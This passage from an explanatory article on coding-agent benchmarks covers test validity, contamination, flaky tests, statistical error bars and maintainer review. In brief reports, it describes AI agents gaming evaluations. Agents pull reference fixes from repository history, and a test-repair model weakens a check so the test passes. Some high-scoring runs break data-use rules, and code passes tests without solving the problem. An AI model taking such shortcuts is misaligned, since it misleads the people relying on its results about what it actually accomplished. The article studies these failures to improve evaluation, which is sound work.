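Low coverage causes false accepts, and the other three mostly cause false rejects. OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find false rejects and miss false accepts. *Probe to Generate* (2026) looked for false accepts. It altered the reference fix for each problem in SWE-bench Verified and ran the existing tests on the altered versions. At least one altered fix passed on 77% of the problems. It then added 1,014 tests for 211 problems, which lowered the scores of the ten best agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. Xie and colleagues found a similar weakness in AtCoder's contest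 tests.

Whether a vague prompt is a flaw is debatable. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists the removal of ambiguous or underspecified problems as a weakness of earlier benchmarks, and real requests are often vague. But a programmer can ask what a vague request means, while an agent in a benchmark has to guess, and the tests may accept only one of several reasonable guesses. OpenAI counted a missing requirement as a flaw only if an agent couldn't reasonably infer it, for instance from nearby code. A team can keep vague requests in its own set as long as the tests accept every reasonable reading.

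### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems or solutions were in a model's training data. Both benchmarks use public GitHub projects, which many model developers also use for training.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

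OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems, with up to 15 turns for each problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so from a problem's ID alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised. On SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

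Other evidence is mixed. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best agents do better on older problems, which have had more time to get into training data, and found no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.07). But it cites research in which models that saw only the problem description named the faulty file 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on unfamiliar projects.

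An agent can also find the answer while it works if the project's history still contains the later fix. Shi reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix from the history in 25% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. Shi doesn't say how often they succeeded. The research firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

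Contamination mainly makes an evaluation set worse at comparing agents. A copied fix may well be correct, and the tests should then accept it, but passing this way is poor evidence that the agent could write a new fix. Overly strict tests make this worse. If a test requires a name that only the original developers would choose, an agent that remembers the fix passes while a better agent that has never seen it fails.

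### DeepSWE, a benchmark with original tasks

Shi's employer, Datacurve, which builds training data for coding models, tried to avoid both problems with its benchmark DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. People wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models couldn't have learned the solutions from the projects' code. The tests, also written by hand, check what the program does and not how the agent wrote it.

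In May 2026, Datacurve compared its benchmark, DeepSWE, with SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each, collected solutions from ten models and had an AI judge decide which were correct. SWE-Bench Pro accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time. DeepSWE's figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

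Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, later got very different results. They took 150 solutions by GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 tasks from each benchmark and used GPT-6 Astra as the judge. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that the judge called right | 80 of 150 | 18 of 150 |
| Wrong solutions that the tests accepted | 28 of 70 (40%) | 26 of 132 (20%) |
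| Right solutions that the tests rejected | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Share of accepted solutions that were wrong | 28 of 82 (34%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| Share of rejections that were mistaken | 26 of 68 (38%) | 5 of 111 (5%) |

DeepSWE's tests accepted a smaller share of wrong solutions than SWE-Bench Pro's, but a larger share of the solutions they accepted were wrong. The tasks were so hard for this agent that it produced few correct solutions, fewer than the wrong ones the tests accepted. This is the reverse of the earlier calculation. On hard tasks, a pass is more likely to be mistaken and a failure is less likely to be.

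The two audits used different judges, agents and samples, which may explain some of the disagreement. According to Shi's talk page, Datacurve measured how often the tests disagreed with the judge, not how often the tests were wrong. The same is true of Lu and colleagues' figures. If GPT-6 Astra was too strict, some of the 26 accepted solutions were correct. Both audits favour DeepSWE over SWE-Bench Pro, but they leave DeepSWE's true error rates uncertain.

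DeepSWE also had a more basic problem at its launch. Four of its 113 reference solutions failed their own tests when Kim (2026) ran them for *Auditing DeepSWE*. All 113 had failed at first because Kim's computer lacked a piece of software. Kim couldn't tell whether the four remaining failures came from faulty tasks, flaky tests or changes in the surrounding software. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so there is little reason to skip it.

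### Difficulty and discrimination

Even with perfect tests, a task helps compare agents only if some of them solve it and others don't. Designers of school exams have long measured this for each question, and researchers now apply the same methods to coding tasks.

The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of agents that solve the task. The discrimination index, as *Learning More from Less* (2026) calculates it, compares the strongest and weakest agents:

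1. Rank the agents by their score on the whole set.
2. Take the top 27% and the bottom 27%.
3. Subtract the share of the bottom group that solves the task from the share of the top group that does.

With 100 agents, the top and bottom groups have 27 each. If 24 of the top group and 6 of the bottom group solve a task, the index is 24/27 − 6/27 = 0.67. If all or none of the agents solve it, the index is zero. A negative index means weaker agents do better on the task than stronger ones, which can happen by chance or because the test is wrong.

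Item response theory goes further by placing agents and tasks on one scale. In its two-parameter model, the chance that an agent solves a task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the agent's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *k* is its discrimination. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The larger *k* is, the faster that chance changes with ability. Take one agent half a unit below a task's difficulty and another half a unit above it. If *k* is 2.3, their chances are 24% and 76%. If *k* is 0.5, they are 44% and 56%, so the result says little about which agent is better. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of school exercises, lists guessing, ambiguous wording and irrelevant complexity as common causes of low discrimination. Coding tasks can have the same faults.

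In the model, the information that one result provides about an agent's ability is *k*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when *P* is 50%. With *k* at 2.3, it is 1.32 for a task that the agent has an even chance of solving and 0.05 for one that it solves 99% of the time, so about 25 of the easier tasks provide as much information as one of the harder tasks.

A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, doesn't help compare them, because it adds the same amount to every score. The model can't estimate such a task's difficulty either, because if every agent solves it, any sufficiently low difficulty fits the results.

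*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. It excluded the 27 tasks that no run had solved, leaving 473. The paper also used a simpler model, in which all tasks discriminate equally, to test agents on fewer tasks. After each result, the method chose the task whose difficulty was closest to the agent's estimated ability. With 25 tasks chosen this way, it placed the agents almost exactly as the full 500 did (a correlation of 0.98). It predicted an agent's full score to within 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 points for the pass rate on 25 random tasks.

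That is a large saving, because a full run costs about $350 to $500, according to Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026). *Agent Psychometrics*, their paper, also shows that difficulty can be partly predicted from a task's description, tests and reference fix, before any agent tries it. But the method needs results from many agents to estimate difficulty, and Bulut cites a warning that 30 are too few for good estimates. A team comparing three agents should instead count the tasks on which their results differ.

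### How a set becomes saturated

A set is saturated when the agents being compared solve nearly all the same tasks. Liu and colleagues measured this on 134 public entries for SWE-bench Verified. The ten best agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks, and none of them solved another 51. Only the remaining 164 tasks could help compare them.

The two leading agents each solved 396 tasks. Both solved 378, neither solved 86, and each solved 18 that the other didn't. McNemar's test, which compares paired results, uses only the tasks on which two agents differ. If they differ on *m* tasks, one agent must solve roughly 1.96√*m* more of them than the other for the difference to be statistically significant. With 36 such tasks, that is about 12 more, for example 24 to 12. Among the top thirty agents, no agent differed significantly from the next one down by this test.

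Whether a task is saturated depends on which agents are being compared. The 336 tasks on which the top ten agents all got the same result had higher average discrimination across the full leaderboard (2.52) than the 164 on which their results differed (1.82). Those 336 tasks separated 2023 agents from 2025 agents well, but teams no longer need that comparison. A team that calculates discrimination from old results could therefore keep the tasks that have stopped being useful.

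Removing the tasks that every agent solves spreads out the scores but adds no evidence. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that separated the top twenty agents, the spread of the top thirty scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no agent was significantly ahead of the next. Separating neighbouring agents with more tasks of the same kind would typically take about 26,000 tasks. The set needs tasks on which the agents' results differ and one agent succeeds more often than the other.

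Harder tasks are the obvious candidates for a discriminating set. In *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests security repairs, even the strongest agent would probably fail 66 of the 250 tasks more often than not. But a task that nobody solves may be broken rather than hard. Liu and colleagues argue that most of the 51 unsolved tasks are hard, because reviewers in 2024 had estimated that a third of them would take a person over an hour. OpenAI found flaws in most of the problems that its model kept failing. Both could be right, since a larger fix has more details that a test can require. The reviewers had estimated that 14% of the 51, about seven tasks, would take less than 15 minutes, so those would be a good place to start looking for faulty tests.

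### Building a discriminating set

A team can apply these lessons to its own set. The central idea is to test the tests with several solutions whose correctness somebody has already established. *Veritas* does this with benchmark tests, using the reference fix, an empty change and a deliberately damaged fix. *Veritas* (2026) reports defects that such checks exposed in six benchmarks. For each task, the procedure could go as follows:

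1. Choose a recent piece of real work from the team's own projects. Restore the code to its earlier state and delete the later history.
2. Write a request that contains every requirement the tests will check.
3. Run the tests on the old code, which should fail, and on the solution the team actually used, which should pass if it meets the request.
4. Have someone who has seen only the request and the old code write a second valid solution, preferably in a different way. If it fails, either a test is too strict or the request leaves something out.
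5. Write a solution that omits one requirement. If it passes, the tests need another case.
6. Repair the request or the tests and run every solution again. Drop the task if the problem remains.

For `allocate`, the second solution could split the positive amount and reverse the signs for a refund. It meets all four requirements, but a test that calls a helper function named `leftover_cents` would reject it. The original program, with its refund fault, can serve as the incomplete solution.

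Writing a task's request takes care because the developer's first message can be incomplete. Lu and colleagues built 242 tasks from recorded conversations between developers and agents, and most depended on requirements that the developer added or changed after the first message. In work that spanned several conversations, requests based on the first message alone included 26% of the requirements, compared with 75% for requests based on the whole record.

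The same researchers automated much of steps 3 to 6. One agent wrote the tests, and another wrote mutants that each broke one requirement. The test writer saw only descriptions of the faults its tests had missed, not the mutants' code, so that it would test the requirement rather than the particular edit. A third agent then attempted the task from the request alone. If the test results disagreed with the test writer's own reading of that attempt, the test writer revised the tests.

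*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) ran the simpler check in step 3 on 200 web applications. Tests for the bug passed in 0.2% of runs with the faulty version and 99.8% of runs with the reference fix. This is an excellent result, but it doesn't show whether the tests would pass a different correct fix or fail a half-finished one.

Lu and colleagues' revisions show that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. According to the AI judge, on 30 tasks where the process changed the tests, the share of Terra's correct solutions that the tests rejected fell from 68% to 34%, but the share of its wrong solutions that they accepted rose from 8% to 24%. The change helps when comparing agents, because the tests' overall accuracy improved, but it may not help when accepting code that nobody reads, because the share of passing solutions that were wrong rose from 16% to 21%. A team with unattended agents should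 look at the two error rates separately and decide how many extra false rejections it would tolerate to prevent one false acceptance.

Passing one additional valid solution doesn't prove that the tests are fair. If a test would reject half of all valid solutions, one solution has a 50% chance of exposing the problem, and three independent ones have an 88% chance. Rejecting every incomplete solution is also limited evidence. If a team writes 50 incomplete solutions and its tests reject them all, the tests could still accept up to about 6% of wrong code, even if those solutions were a random sample of the agent's mistakes. The sample would also have to be new, because the team has already repaired its tests until they rejected the old solutions.

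The team should then run the agents it is considering with the model, tools and settings it plans to use. Lu and colleagues found that the model Kimi K3 solved 39.3% of their tasks in one harness and 30.9% in another. Bulut attributes most of the variation between agents to the model and less to the harness, but an eight-point difference could easily change which agent a team chooses.

These runs show which tasks separate the candidates. Tasks that all of them solve can move to a smaller set that the team runs occasionally, in case a new version gets worse. If none of them solves a task, someone should read the failed attempts before deciding that the task is hard. The number of tasks needed depends on how small a difference matters. If the team gives two agents separate sets of 100 tasks, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more, according to Liu and colleagues. Giving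 both agents the same tasks usually allows a finer comparison. Liu and colleagues also advise periodically drawing new tasks from recent work, because a private set becomes saturated for the same reason as a public one.

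## What makes an evaluation set reliable

An evaluation set is reliable if it always gives the same verdict on the same code, and valid if that verdict is right. A reliable set can still be wrong every time. Suppose the only refund test for `allocate` expects `[-33, -33, -34]`, which contains the same rounding mistake as the original program's output. The original program will pass this test every time, and a correct program will always fail it.

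Rerunning a test that gives the same wrong verdict every time can't expose the mistake. Repetition only helps when verdicts vary, which can happen because a test is flaky, the environment has changed, or a language model that judges the code answers differently the second time. When a set is used to measure an agent instead of judging a change, the agent also writes different code on each attempt, and the score depends on which tasks the set contains.

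### Flaky tests

Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests, and each fails on correct code once in a thousand runs. If these failures are independent, the chance that a run has none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A rule that every test must pass would therefore reject correct code about 63% of the time.

Flaky tests often fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) examined 810 flaky tests from 24 Java projects and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs. The average cluster had 13.5 tests. If 1,000 tests each failed falsely in 0.1% of runs, independent failures would affect 63% of runs, but only 9.5% would be affected if the tests failed in 100 groups of ten. Tests in a cluster also share a cause, so one repair can fix several of them.

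Large companies have found many flaky tests. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test started to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. According to GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020), flaky tests had caused a failed build on 1 in 11 commits (saved changes) to the company's main codebase. Atlassian's *Taming test flakiness* attributes up to 21% of failed builds on the main branch of the frontend of Jira, its project-tracking software, to flaky tests. In Jira's backend the figure was about 15%, and the reruns wasted over 150,000 hours of developers' time a year. The companies measured different things, so these percentages can't be used to rank them.

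### What a retry hides

Most teams deal with flaky tests by rerunning them. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chromium browser project's CI system reruns a failed test up to five times and lets the build through if any rerun passes. At Google, developers could mark a test as flaky, and it then reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Retries remove nearly all false alarms. If a test fails spuriously once in a thousand runs, a single retry reduces that to once in a million.

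But faulty code can also fail intermittently. Suppose a test picks a random total, splits it equally among three people, refunds it and checks that everyone is back at zero. The original `allocate` fails this test whenever the total isn't divisible by three, which is two-thirds of the time, and each failure is due to a real bug. Under Chromium's rule, the build would fail only if the program failed six times in a row. The chance of that is (2/3)⁶, or 9%, so the suite would accept the faulty program 91% of the time.

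Drawing the random bills once and storing them fixes this, because every run then uses the same ones. That doesn't work when the randomness comes from the program, as in a race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. If a race condition causes one payment in ten to be charged twice, a good test fails in a tenth of its runs, and a rule that requires three failures in a row reports the fault in only one of every thousand sets of three runs. Micco warns that quarantine, which takes a flaky test out of the decision until somebody repairs it, could also mask a race condition.

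Haben and colleagues studied 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds and found that tests that were flaky at some point also revealed more than a third of the regressions. They also tested tools that predict which tests are flaky. The tools had a precision of 99.2%, but a team that dismissed every failure they flagged would have missed 76.2% of the regressions. This was possible because false alarms far outnumbered real failures. The loss might be larger, since the researchers counted a failure as real only if the test failed on every rerun. They therefore classified any intermittent fault in the browser as flakiness.

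Retries are more useful for investigating a failure than for dismissing it. A team could run the failing test 100 times on the submitted code and 100 times on a program it knows to be correct. If the test fails ten times on the new code and never on the correct program, the new code is probably at fault. If it fails about equally often on both, somebody needs to repair the test. The team can hold the change until it knows whether the code or the test is at fault.

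Repairing a flaky test can also stop it from catching bugs. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang et al., 2025) describes a system at Uber that uses a language model to repair flaky tests. One test checked that a program made a certain call in the background, but the test sometimes finished before the call happened. When the model could see only the test's code, it first tried to remove the check and then changed it to pass even if the call never came. This made the test repeatable but unable to detect a missing call. The correct repair made the test wait for the call. Uber's developers review these repairs and accepted 51.8% of them. Without a reviewer, a team could at least require the repaired test to fail on a mutant that skips the call.

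### Flakiness in tests that AI systems write

Limited evidence suggests that AI-written tests are flakier than human ones. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, searched Python test files for code that often causes flakiness, such as fixed waiting times, random numbers and file access. They found an average of 0.41 such warning signs per file in about 180,000 files from agents' pull requests, compared with 0.30 in about 25,000 files from human pull requests. They didn't run the tests, and many tests that open a file are stable.

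In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, extend the test suites of four database systems, and ran each test 30 times. In SAP HANA, 0.07% of the existing tests were flaky, as were 0.29% and 0.39% of the passing tests that the two models wrote. The models' percentages come from only five and six flaky tests. In MySQL, one model's tests were flaky less often than the existing tests, and the other's slightly more often. In SQLite and DuckDB, none of the existing tests were flaky, but about 100 of the more than 300,000 passing generated tests were.

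Of the 115 flaky tests across all four systems, 72 assumed that results would come back in a certain order, although a database guarantees an order only when the query specifies one. The models also copied flakiness from the tests they received as examples. When the researchers added to those examples a check that failed half the time, the models reproduced it in about two-thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests. A team should therefore repair its flaky tests before an agent uses them as examples.

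Thirty runs are enough to catch a flaky test that fails 15% of the time, but they have only a 3% chance of catching one that fails once in a thousand runs. Reading a test's code can't replace running it. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt and Kessel (2026) found that three language models struggled to recognise flaky tests from their code. After reviewing 50 examples by hand, they concluded that the code doesn't always contain enough information to tell whether a test is flaky.

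### Changes in the environment

A verdict can also change because the code's environment has changed. Suppose the bill splitter's tests download the latest version of a currency library, and a new release rounds differently, so code that passed on Monday fails on Friday. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) separates such failures from flaky ones because they recur on every run, even though the patch being tested didn't cause them. Retrying therefore doesn't reveal the problem, but running the suite on a known-good program does, because that program now fails too.

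A test that is stable in one environment may not be stable in another. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) describes tests in the OpenStack family of cloud software that were flaky in some projects and stable in others.

The memory available to a coding agent can affect its score on an evaluation set. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. With no limit, 0.5% did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

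Some of this was noise and some was a real change in what the tasks measured. As resources rose to three times the recommended amount, fewer tasks crashed, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent began to succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed allocation and a separate, higher limit, and suggests being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless both agents ran on matching setups. Terminal-Bench used this method to set the limits in version 4.0, which also repaired 19 tasks that were flaky or badly specified.

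### Randomness in the agent

An agent's randomness affects any measurement of the agent, but not the verdict on a change it has already submitted, because that code is fixed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setup, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the setup, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

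Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), didn't remove the variation. Small numerical differences in running the model can still change a token, and the rest of the attempt then builds on that token. In two attempts at one Django task, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

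The number of runs needed to compare two agents grows quickly as the difference between them shrinks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *δ* points at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*²

runs of the whole set, where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. With the median value that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs and a 1-point difference takes 36.

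On a single task, scores can vary more between identical runs than between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked three agents, each with two models, to improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages (0.0095). Comparing pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably comparing agents that differ as much as these did would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

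### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two easily confused measures. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of eight attempts is almost certain to succeed, but all eight succeed only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

Both can be estimated from *n* recorded attempts at a task, of which *c* succeeded. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard formula for the first, and Bjarnason and colleagues give both:

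pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, any three attempts must include a success, so pass@3 is 100%. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%.

Agents can solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.60% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share solved every time, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth in average success, at 58.31%, but second in solving tasks every time, at 46.89%. Astra must be very dependable on nearly half of the tasks and much weaker on the rest, because with a 58% chance on every task it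 would almost never succeed 20 times in a row.

A team that wants to leave Astra unattended can find out which kinds of work it handles dependably and assign it only those. The team couldn't do this with an agent that fails at random a tenth of the time on every kind of work, even if that agent's average success rate were higher.

For unattended work, pass^*k* is usually the figure that matters, because nobody is there to pick out the attempt that worked. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, uses it for a similar reason. Pass@*k* is relevant if something else can reliably choose among the attempts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts improved the result only after they had rejected attempts that broke the rules on data use. Ten of the 312 runs broke those rules, and they included the seven highest scores, so choosing by score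 alone would have favoured runs that a team should reject.

### Randomness in a model used as judge

A language model that judges code may approve a change on one reading and reject it on the next. *AssetOpsBench* has its judge assess each attempt five times and averages the results. Taking a majority vote works similarly. Suppose a judge is right about a certain change 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. Two single verdicts then disagree 32% of the time. A majority verdict from five readings is right 94% of the time, and two such verdicts disagree only 11% of the time.

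Taking a majority vote over several readings doesn't help if the judge tends to misunderstand the change. If each reading is right only 30% of the time, a majority of five is more repeatable but right only 16% of the time. Before relying on a vote, a team should therefore test the judge on changes already known to be correct or incorrect.

### How many tasks are enough

Even if every verdict were right and repeatable, a score would still depend on which tasks are in the set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from all those that could have been in it. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 500 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, that is

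1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points either way. At a pass rate of 80% it is 3.5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks.

Running the agent several times on each task also narrows the interval, but only up to a point, because repeated runs average out the agent's randomness but not the luck in the choice of tasks. Miller gives an example in which the agent's chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the tasks. With 500 such tasks, four attempts at each would reduce the margin of error from 4.4 percentage points to 3.1, and no number of attempts could reduce it below 2.5.

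The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which they often aren't. Miller found that on tests with several questions about the same text, the correct standard error could be over three times the simple one. Coding tasks from one repository raise the same problem, since an agent that understands the project's structure will probably do better on all of them. A clustered standard error corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of tasks in the same group. The term is positive when both results are above the average or both are below it.

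For groups of equal size *m*, a correlation of *ρ* between results within a group multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Suppose 500 tasks come from ten repositories, 50 from each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The factor is √5.9, or 2.4, and the interval grows from 4.4 points either way to 10.6. Even the wider interval is optimistic, because ten repositories are too few to estimate the variation between them well. A team needs this correction if it wants to predict results on other repositories, but not if it works only on these ten. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does these calculations for language model evaluations.

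### The rule of three

The interval formula breaks down when a program passes everything. With a pass rate of 100%, the standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. A different calculation gives a sensible answer:

1. If a program fails on a share *p* of cases, it passes *n* random cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Find the *p* at which this probability is only 5%. A larger failure rate would make a clean result even less likely.
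3. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

By the rule of three, if `allocate` splits 300 randomly chosen bills correctly, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 bills, and showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million. A computer can check that many bills if it has an oracle for them, but no team has 3 million coding tasks for an evaluation set.

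The bound holds only if the cases are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive. Suppose someone writes 300 tests by hand, all of them charges, and the original `allocate` passes every one. If 4% of real bills are refunds with equal weights and spare cents, it gets at least 4% of bills wrong, four times the bound. A random sample of 300 real bills would almost certainly have included at least one such refund.

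Hand-picked tests can also make a program look less reliable than it is. A good tester looks for awkward cases, so a program that passes 300 of them may fail far less than 1% of the time in ordinary use. The tests are still worth having because they may well find faults that a random sample would miss, but they don't provide a failure rate. A random sample that the agent has already used to improve its program doesn't provide one either.

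### When the test runner is at fault

The software that runs the tests can be wrong too, as Sion and April found when theirs ran some tests without their inputs. These were parametrised tests, in which one piece of code runs on a list of inputs. For `allocate`, such a test might look like this:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("total", [99, 100, 101])
def test_refund(total):
    charge = allocate(total, [1, 1, 1])
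    refund = allocate(-total, [1, 1, 1])
    assert [c + r for c, r in zip(charge, refund)] == [0, 0, 0]
```

The testing tool pytest should call `test_refund` three times, once for each total. The researchers' runner would have called it once, with no total, and recorded the resulting Python error as a failure.

The researchers identified tests with wrong expected answers by running them on a correct program, so the defect looked like a problem with the verifiers. It accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they counted as invalid, and raised the apparent share of invalid tests from about 1% or 2% to between 7% and 11%.

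The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A builder's complaint exposed this defect, but nobody complains about a pass. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) mentions research on CI jobs that didn't complete their work but still counted as successful. A few habits would catch most problems of both kinds:

- Run the suite on a known-good program before using it on an agent's code, and again whenever the environment changes. If it passes 300 times in a row, the rule of three puts its rate of false failures below about 1% under those conditions. Run it on a known-bad program as well, since a runner that skips every test would also pass the good one.
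- Report tests that couldn't run separately from tests that failed. The change should still wait, but whoever maintains the suite should look at the error first. If the test runs normally on the known-good program, the agent's code is probably what stopped it.
- Pin the environment, which means fixing the exact version of every package and tool. Then store a hash of the tests and the environment with each verdict. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a different hash shows that something has changed even if the name is the same.

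A version number can also show which old results are still usable. In Terminal-Bench's scheme, a change to the first number means agents must attempt the tasks again, for instance because the tasks' prompts or memory limits have changed. A change to the second means only the grading has changed, so the maintainers can regrade the old attempts. A change to the third leaves the old results valid. A team that accepts agents' code could use the same scheme. If it later finds that a test was broken, it can use the stored hashes to find every change it accepted based on that test and run the corrected test on each one.

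## What passing tests leave unmeasured

Suppose the suite for `allocate` has correct expected answers, kills every mutant and gives the same result on every run. If an agent repairs the refund fault and its change passes, the project might still be wrong to accept it. The agent may have reformatted forty unrelated files or duplicated rounding code that the project already had. The program may also let a customer cheat. If someone enters weights of `[2, -1]` for a 100-cent bill, it returns `[200, -100]`, so the first person pays two dollars and the second receives one. This answer meets all four written requirements, since the parts sum to the total, no cents remain and a refund reverses the charge exactly.

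Automatic checks can find many such problems, but each check leaves something for a person to decide:

| Problem | Example | Automatic check | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded edits | The agent reformats forty other files | Limits on which files and how many lines may change | Whether an unexpected edit was necessary |
| Poor structure | The agent copies existing rounding code | Style checkers and tools that find duplicate code | Whether the design suits the project |
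| Weak tests | The agent's new test checks only that the parts sum to the total | Running the test on the old code and on mutants | Whether the expected answers are right |
| Security holes | A customer enters a negative weight | Tests that attempt an attack | Which uses the program should refuse |
| Slow performance | The program takes hours on a very long list | A speed test on large inputs | How fast is fast enough |
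| Unspecified behaviour | Every weight is zero, and the program crashes | Random inputs that look for crashes | What the program should do instead |

Performance is probably the easiest of these to test once someone has chosen a limit. Suppose a company uses `allocate` to divide a payment among a million shareholders, and 500,000 cents are left over. The program sorts the remainders once, which takes roughly 20 million comparisons. A version that searches the whole list again for each leftover cent would need about 500 billion. Both versions split a restaurant bill instantly, so only a test with a long list would reveal the difference. Timings vary between machines, so the test should compare the new program with the old one on the same machine.

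### What maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would merge code that passes a benchmark's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for the benchmark's tasks, and 265 of those changes had passed the tests. Nobody told them whether a person or an agent had written each change.

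Maintainers don't always agree about good code. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. To allow for this, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted has an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, compared with 35 points before. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

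The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 human changes. Its margin of error is about 13 points, so the adjusted rate in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

The maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they didn't solve the problem, some because they broke other code, and some because they were of poor quality, for instance verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests have known gaps, and better tests could have caught many of the first two kinds of failure, but tests of behaviour generally can't catch poor quality.

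The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 got few additional changes accepted, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

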